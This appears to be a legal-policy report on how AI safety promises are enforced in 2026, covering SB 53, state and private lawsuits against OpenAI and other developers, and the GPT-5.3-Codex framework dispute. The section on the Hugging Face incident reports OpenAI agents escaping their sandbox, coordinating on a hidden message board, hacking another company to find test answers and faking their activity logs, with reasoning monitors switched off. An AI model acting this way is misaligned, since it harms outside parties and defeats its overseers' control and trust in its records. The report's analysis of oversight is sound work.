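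The benefits to a competitor are easier to see. OpenAI had to raise money for almost two years while a court considered whether to dismantle its structure, and the verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. The trial also kept questions about Altman's honesty in the news for weeks. Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune journalist whom Goldman quotes, had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point". Whatever his motives, Musk could have gained from this without winning. The public learned about the safety committee only as a by-product of the lawsuit.

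### The 2025 agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI needed to satisfy the governments of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, before it could restructure. The restructuring turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and a stake of about a quarter in it.

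California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection the next day with largely the same conditions, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced. The main safety terms are more specific than the founding promise:

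| Term | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests | The rule is in the company's charter, but critics doubt that directors follow it |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and can halt a model's release | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
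| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No report found by early December 2026 |

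The first term is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, which lets directors trade safety against profit. But its effect depends on what the mission requires. OpenAI has dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, and one scholar told Fortune that this would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. A director could also defend a quick release as good for humanity, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove that the real motive was revenue.

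The agreements also commit the company to OpenAI's charter, which contains an unusual safety pledge. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it. The pledge would require OpenAI to give up its business when it was most valuable. OpenAI has said little about how it would decide whether another project qualified.

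Only the two attorneys general can readily enforce these terms. Bonta signed on behalf of the people of California, but his signature does not let individual Californians sue, and courts seldom allow outsiders to enforce a government's agreement with a company. OpenAI must meet regularly with both offices and give them 21 days' notice before certain changes to the nonprofit's control. If a dispute arises, the attorneys general can go to court.

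### A year of compliance, mostly out of sight

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 OpenAI commitments in September 2026. The lawyers judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight others because they saw no sign of a breach. They rated three as potentially broken, one as partly met and one as uncertain, and the other two were not yet due. They did not label any commitment as definitely broken. The lawyers are critics of the restructuring and had good reason to look for breaches, but they relied almost entirely on public information. The contract that gives the safety committee its power is secret, so they could not confirm that it was still in force.

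Their strongest complaint concerns the safety committee's independence and resources. Its members are part-time directors, and at the time of the review all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. So the same people are supposed to run the business and, as nonprofit directors, stop it from making unsafe decisions.

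Christiano's appointment met the agreement's requirement for another independent director about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum because only two of the 11 directors now serve the nonprofit alone, but this is a criticism of the agreement more than of OpenAI's compliance with it.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission appears to be late. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and more than a month after the first anniversary, OpenAI does not seem to have published one. OpenAI could argue that "annually" refers to a calendar or financial year, which would give it more time. The delay matters because the report is the only safety term designed to inform the public. Critics want the report to disclose when the committee has delayed a model and what it knew about earlier safety incidents.

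A public enforcer may also want things that have little to do with safety. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions Bonta won. A state that wants to keep a large employer has a reason not to press it too hard. Competitors also try to influence the attorney general. In December 2024, Meta urged Bonta to stop OpenAI's conversion (The Markup, 2025). Before the Musk trial, OpenAI asked him to investigate Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg for allegedly working together against it (Russell, *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*). However, Bonta could ignore both requests, unlike a judge in a private suit.

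### California goes to court

California opened an investigation in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment in July and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it kept its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that California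 was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Bonta sued under the UCL and the law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. He did not sue for breach of the 2025 agreement, even though it deals directly with safety decisions. A likely reason is that a breach would be harder to prove. The state might have to show what directors were thinking when they approved a test, whereas under the UCL it can compare OpenAI's public statements with what happened. The UCL also provides for penalties.

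The size of those penalties would depend on how a judge counted violations, because the maximum is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the judge counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, a negligible amount for a company valued at $852 billion in March. If the judge instead counted a violation for each of a million Californians reached by a false statement, one defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. A penalty against the foundation would also come out of charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect. The state's requests for a court order changing OpenAI's practices and for any profits from the alleged violations may therefore matter more.

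Even California has struggled to get information from OpenAI. The state's lawyers complain that the company answered their subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order the company to produce its records, and the state's lawyers can ask Kolter what his committee knew about the earlier escapes.

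## Safety frameworks under SB 53, where only the state can sue

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under older, more general laws, even though the state's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, had been in force since January. Only the attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53, so the law's first year is a test of how well a binding safety pledge works when a single public office has to enforce it.

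### How a framework becomes binding

SB 53 covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, and risks from models the developer uses internally. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

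The developer decides what its framework promises. If it promises only to consider outside testing case by case, it complies by considering it. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a framework requires an outside test of whether each model could help build a biological weapon. A developer that didn't want to wait for the result could delete the requirement on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. It would break its framework only if it released the untested model while the requirement was still in place.

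Other duties apply whatever the developer has promised. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

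SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for failing to follow the framework. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework and skips a safeguard has still broken the law, even if its claim to have complied is excused.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined. To reduce opposition to the bill, lawmakers cut this maximum from $10 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and made developers' assessments of internal risks confidential, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy Committee (2025).

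Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. But SB 53 says it does not limit remedies under existing law, so a subscriber who lost money might try to base a UCL suit on a breach. The developer would reply that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the state, and a court could accept either reading.

The attorney general also has no routine way to find out about breaches. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic check on compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

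Whistleblowers are the only private people who clearly can sue under SB 53, and only over retaliation. An employee who reports a breach to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company can sue if the company punishes them for it. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to, say, their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. A safety researcher who reports a skipped test doesn't have to connect the skipped test to a federal payment, as they would under the False Claims Act.

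SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill late in the process, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Whistleblowers receive no share of any penalty. Their reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to find breaches.

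### New York's RAISE Act

New York has copied much of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk describes how it differs:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
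| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with some powers for the Department of Financial Services |
| Private suits | Only the attorney general can recover penalties | Expressly no private right of action |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None |

The most useful difference may be that New York is creating a specialist office that can write rules. If developers exploit a gap in the law, the office may be able to close it without a new statute. Large developers will pay for the office, so it will not compete with schools or police for funding.

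Congress could also override both laws. Federal law prevails where it conflicts with SB 53, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement to publish a safety framework, as Gallagher notes.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law.

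The dispute was about when OpenAI had to protect against misalignment, meaning a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding what it can do or sabotaging research. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring such safeguards for any model with high cyber capability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

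The ambiguity predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier commentary, concluded that high cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale use inside the company. That supports the Midas Project's reading but leaves some doubt. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, wrote in a post on X, reported by Nolan, that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

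Even on OpenAI's reading, its evidence was thin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI cautiously treated the model's cyber capability as "high" because it could not rule that out, but it treated the lack of evidence on autonomy as reassuring.

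OpenAI probably didn't have the safeguards, whether or not they were required. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. A judge who preferred the Midas Project's reading could therefore find that OpenAI broke its framework, but still excuse its statements as reasonable and made in good faith.

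No judge has had the chance to rule on the alleged violation, so other developers still don't know how a court would read an ambiguous framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It may have rejected the complaint, may still be looking into it, or may never have investigated it. In September, Not For Private Gain, whose lawyers were looking for breaches, described the violation only as something that "some have claimed". A Proposition 65 plaintiff gets an answer if the attorney general thinks a case has no merit, but the Midas Project got none that it could act on.

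Google had a similar dispute that month. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a new version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, Google may also have missed SB 53's deadline for publishing a report, but outsiders can't check which model a company was running.

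### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The older Preparedness Framework stayed in effect as company policy. Not For Private Gain compared them and found that the new document leaves out or weakens several promises:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
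|---|---|---|
| A model reaches "critical" capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges risks and safeguards | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Group not given this responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

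Events in August show why it matters which document is binding. OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached critical cyber capability. The Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for that level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. The company said it would now update the framework, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. By September the framework had not changed. If the Preparedness Framework were binding, the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had resumed development too early, though it might not have, since the run may not have involved Astra. As its critics describe it, the new framework contains no promise for the attorney general to enforce.

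OpenAI narrowed the part of its safety promise that a court could enforce, but it kept its more demanding framework, and evidently still felt some pressure to follow it when it slowed work on Astra. SB 53 may have encouraged the narrowing. Anthropic had done much the same just before the law took effect, when it published a thin compliance document alongside its more detailed policy. Both companies could choose which promises to make binding, and both chose the weaker set. But OpenAI also had to satisfy the EU, and may simply have found it convenient to have a single document for regulators.

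California could contest even that on two grounds, if its attorney general were willing to. First, SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits this description whatever OpenAI calls it. Second, the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that it follows the Preparedness Framework but did not, relabelling the document would not protect it.

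### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models began exploiting flaws in their training environment to reach the internet in May 2026. From 12 May, agents working on unrelated tasks left each other messages on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed this but did not understand its significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

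The agents then broke out again. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, stole credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its models were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

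The safeguards at issue in the Codex dispute were meant for this kind of behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented them, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these tests. A successful complaint in February might not have prevented the hack, since different models were involved and OpenAI might have installed the monitors everywhere except in its hacking tests. But the incident suggests that the complaint concerned more than wording.

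SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the state. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

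The state's position is debatable. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A plaintiff could argue that the exclusion therefore did not apply and that hundreds of agents attacking a real company showed a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that stealing test answers falls far short of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A judge might have had to decide if SB 53 had a citizen-suit provision, but without one, the state's reading stands unless the attorney general challenges it.

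The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to release them and let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI set the terms, which limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the trouble had begun in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

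State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI and other companies opposed it.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask for a stricter SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It asked that the law cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout a model's development.

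The amendment would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It apparently would not have covered the secret message board or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, because no other company's information was at risk. Those two incidents were the warnings an outside regulator could have used to prevent the attack. As The Next Web describes the request, it also would not have raised penalties or let anyone except the state sue.

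OpenAI had its own reasons to want the change. It was already paying for tighter security, which Fortune (2026) reports had required "substantial engineering work", and a legal duty would impose similar costs on competitors. This self-interest doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Calvin, who is often critical of OpenAI, welcomed its acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release.

The legislature had only days left in its session. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The reporting gap evidently remained a concern in November, when *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, urged California to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. The report defends the law as a way to gather evidence for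 better policies later. If that is the law's purpose, it has started poorly, because the year's most serious known incident fell outside its reporting rules.

### Florida, eight more states and the federal government

Other public enforcers can sue without SB 53. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. Like California's prosecutors under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), these states generally don't have to show a loss, and they can sue over promises that appear in no safety framework.

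The states' cases rely partly on a pledge of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible the following May, and Fortune reported at the time that the team had never received the promised share.

This pledge is easier to test than a promise to develop AI safely, because OpenAI's records should show how much computing power it had and who used it. But the wording gives OpenAI some defences. The four years don't end until July 2027, and the 20% applies to what OpenAI had in 2023. If its capacity has since grown tenfold, OpenAI could meet the pledge with 2% of what it has today. OpenAI might also count safety research by other teams. The states would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI never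 meant to provide the computing power, or kept taking credit for the pledge after deciding not to fulfil it.

Having many possible enforcers makes it harder for a developer to avoid a lawsuit by staying on good terms with one, but enforcers can still have strategic motives for suing. Most state attorneys general are elected and may run for higher office, so they can gain from the publicity of suing a famous company even if the case fails.

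The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive business practices, and private parties can't sue under its statute. It has used this power against companies that broke voluntary promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of violating its own privacy assurances. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for violating an order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order that had settled the earlier case. In 2023 the FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI that covered data security and false statements about people, and in 2025 it demanded information from OpenAI and six other companies about companion chatbots. Neither inquiry was mainly about safety frameworks.

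It is too early to say whether the state suits have changed OpenAI's conduct. In August, after Florida sued, OpenAI stopped some work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, and paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributed these steps to Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face incident, not the lawsuit. OpenAI also said it had extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. A lawsuit may have added pressure that the company didn't mention in its announcements. But the motion Florida filed in September can't explain the August pauses, because OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run by then.

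## Suits by users, nonprofits and subscribers against AI developers in 2026

AI developers also faced suits in 2026 from private plaintiffs with very different aims. Families sought damages from OpenAI for deaths and mental breakdowns they blamed on ChatGPT. Four nonprofits asked a judge to stop five companies from developing new models, while a group of subscribers accused four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down. None of these suits is mainly about a broken safety pledge, but they affect how legally risky it is for a developer to work with rivals on safety or speak frankly about risk.

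### Deaths and injuries blamed on ChatGPT

California courts can send similar lawsuits to one judge, who decides the questions they share. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reported the first dozen suits against OpenAI in June. By December, Judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 such suits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

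Five of the first eight suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Other plaintiffs survived delusions that they attribute to ChatGPT, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists debt and involuntary hospitalization among the results. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew Mathias into dark philosophical conversations but did not end them or alert anyone when he spoke of killing himself.

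Most of the plaintiffs rely on negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a family has to show that a defect in ChatGPT caused the death, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service and that strict liability covers only products. The National Law Review predicts that a ruling for OpenAI on this point would be "dispositive". That seems too strong, because the families could still pursue their negligence claims.

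In 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot app was a product, in a suit against its developer, Character.AI. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the judge treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not about the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, failing to check users' ages could be a defect, but a chatbot's gloomy view of life probably could not. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026.

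No jury has yet heard a ChatGPT death case. The rulings so far are mostly procedural. For example, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while a related case continued in state court (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). Causation will probably be the hardest issue at trial. In the case of Adam Raine, who died at 16, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

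### OpenAI's safety rules as evidence

Raine's parents allege that OpenAI weakened its own rules on suicide. Its earlier guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI published new rules that instructed the model to stay in the conversation and offer support. The change may have been sensible, since a chatbot that suddenly stops answering may not help a person in crisis. A tort suit can still challenge it, though a suit over a pledge could not, because OpenAI was free to rewrite its rules and broke no promise by following the new ones. A jury could treat the old rule as evidence that OpenAI knew of a safer design and gave it up.

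One plaintiff similarly argues in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI's models are defective partly because the company removed safety measures it had once considered essential.

OpenAI's internal safety work can also become evidence. The law firm Edelson (2026) represents plaintiffs suing over a mass shooting in Canada. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the attacker's account months before the shooting, and that a safety team judged the threat credible and urged the company's leaders to tell the police. The leaders allegedly overruled the team and only closed the account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. If the allegations are true, the plaintiffs have a strong case largely because OpenAI monitored its users, which created a record that a developer without monitoring would not have.

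Some plaintiffs add UCL claims, not all of which allege a false statement. McGuireWoods (2025) describes one family's argument that ChatGPT's show of clinical empathy amounted to practising psychotherapy without a licence. The family is using the UCL to enforce a licensing law rather than a promise OpenAI made.

### What OpenAI changed after the first suits

Raine's parents sued in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month and reported in October that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers in mental-health conversations by 65% to 80%. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits, from ChatGPT.

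The suit probably hastened the parental controls, which came soon after it. But the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were also pressing OpenAI about children's safety that September. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people still used it. The 65% to 80% figure comes closest to measuring a change in conduct, but OpenAI chose the test and graded the answers itself. Nobody appears to have compared OpenAI's record with that of a chatbot company that had not been sued.

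Parental controls also depend on parents seeing a need for them. Habib's father said his family never worried about ChatGPT. Mathias died almost seven months after OpenAI introduced the controls.

California law bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, so companies have less reason to worry that fixing a product will be used against them in court. But the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this protection does not apply to strict liability claims. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families may be able to cite the parental controls as evidence that the earlier version was defective.

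### The nonprofits' suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year. The plaintiffs in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* are the fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

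Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful under the UCL:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in a repeating cycle
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- putting advanced systems into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
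- deploying systems that their developers may be unable to contain

None of these claims depends on a pledge. The nonprofits object to the development itself, so a developer that had kept every promise in its safety framework could still lose. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits asked the judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

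No statute bans superintelligence, so the nonprofits argue that the companies broke public nuisance law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. In California, a private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different from everyone else's. By treating the nuisance as an unlawful business practice, the nonprofits may hope to avoid that rule and meet only the standing requirement of the state's Unfair Competition Law, but a judge might not allow this.

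To establish standing, the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from the companies' models, an argument the California Medical Association used successfully against Aetna. Because they allege a nuisance rather than a false statement, they don't have to show that they relied on anything the companies said. But the companies can argue that a group such as the Alliance for Secure AI, which exists to warn people about AI, diverted nothing by issuing those warnings. Public Citizen, which works on many other subjects, may find it easier to show which projects it gave up.

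The evidence of past harm is also uneven. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July attack on Hugging Face and four later discoveries: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, entry to an Australian health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to paywalled Georgia vote counts. All five involved OpenAI or Anthropic models. They may justify an order to test hacking agents more safely but are much weaker grounds for forbidding Meta to train a new model.

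Even a sympathetic judge might refuse to decide the case. California courts can decline UCL claims that would require them to set complex economic policy, and ordering five of the world's largest developers to halt AI development would clearly do that. The order would also leave every other developer free to continue.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it, so the companies' formal replies were not due before mid-December.

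### Whether lawsuits discourage warnings about AI

The nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk, who compared AI development to "summoning the demon". They also quote Sam Altman, who said in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

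These warnings help the nonprofits because a company that knows about a danger is easier to hold responsible for it. In 2017, for example, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance partly because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. An executive's estimate makes it hard for the company to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm, though it does not prove that a model is dangerous.

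The risk is that executives will stop giving such estimates. A developer can also be sued for sounding too confident. Four days after the nonprofits sued OpenAI and cited its chief executive's warnings, California sued the company, alleging that it had reassured the public too much. A cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI's staff to say nothing about risk, much as Nike stopped publishing reports about its factories.

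The burden would also fall unevenly. If frank statements made a developer more likely to lose, the companies that told the public least about risk would have an advantage in court. Amodei gave a number, and the nonprofits put it near the top of their case. They found nothing as striking from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who had written of "many important concerns".

Some disclosures are compulsory, which limits the damage. The nonprofits also cite a warning in Anthropic's share-offering document that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Anthropic could not safely have left out a risk it considered important, because investors could have sued over the omission. SB 53 also requires companies to disclose risk summaries. The threat is greater to voluntary disclosures, such as interviews and research papers. The nonprofits quote one such paper,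 in which Google DeepMind discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

Lawsuits would do more harm if they discouraged warnings inside a company. After the Canadian shooting suits, a developer's lawyers might tell safety staff to raise concerns by telephone rather than in writing, or advise the company not to look for threats that it would then have to act on. Fewer warnings would then reach managers who could respond. Karnofsky described a similar pressure on developers not to find that their models have crossed a threshold.

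So far there is little sign that lawsuits have made AI developers less open about risk. Two months after Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure that was obviously useful to plaintiffs. In September 2026, when many suits against developers were already pending, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Leaders have other reasons to talk about risk, including recruiting safety researchers and shaping regulation. But the nonprofits' suit is too recent to have had much effect, and nobody outside the companies knows how many warnings their lawyers have deleted.

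Silence would also give a company only limited protection, because the nonprofits could still cite the attack on Hugging Face even without quotations from executives. If the judge dismisses the nonprofits' case early, executives may conclude that their own warnings carry little legal risk.

### Subscribers who sued over a slowdown

Amodei's essay of 12 September called on AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety measures could catch up. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

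The subscribers argue that AI developers improve their models quickly because each fears losing customers to the others. If the developers agree to slow down, the argument goes, a subscriber paying $20 a month gets a worse model than competition would have produced for the same price. Antitrust law protects buyers from agreements that reduce quality as well as from those that raise prices.

The plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. Companies may lawfully hold the same opinion, and one can praise a rival's essay without promising to follow it. Altman's reply may help the plaintiffs, though. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for one before starting work.

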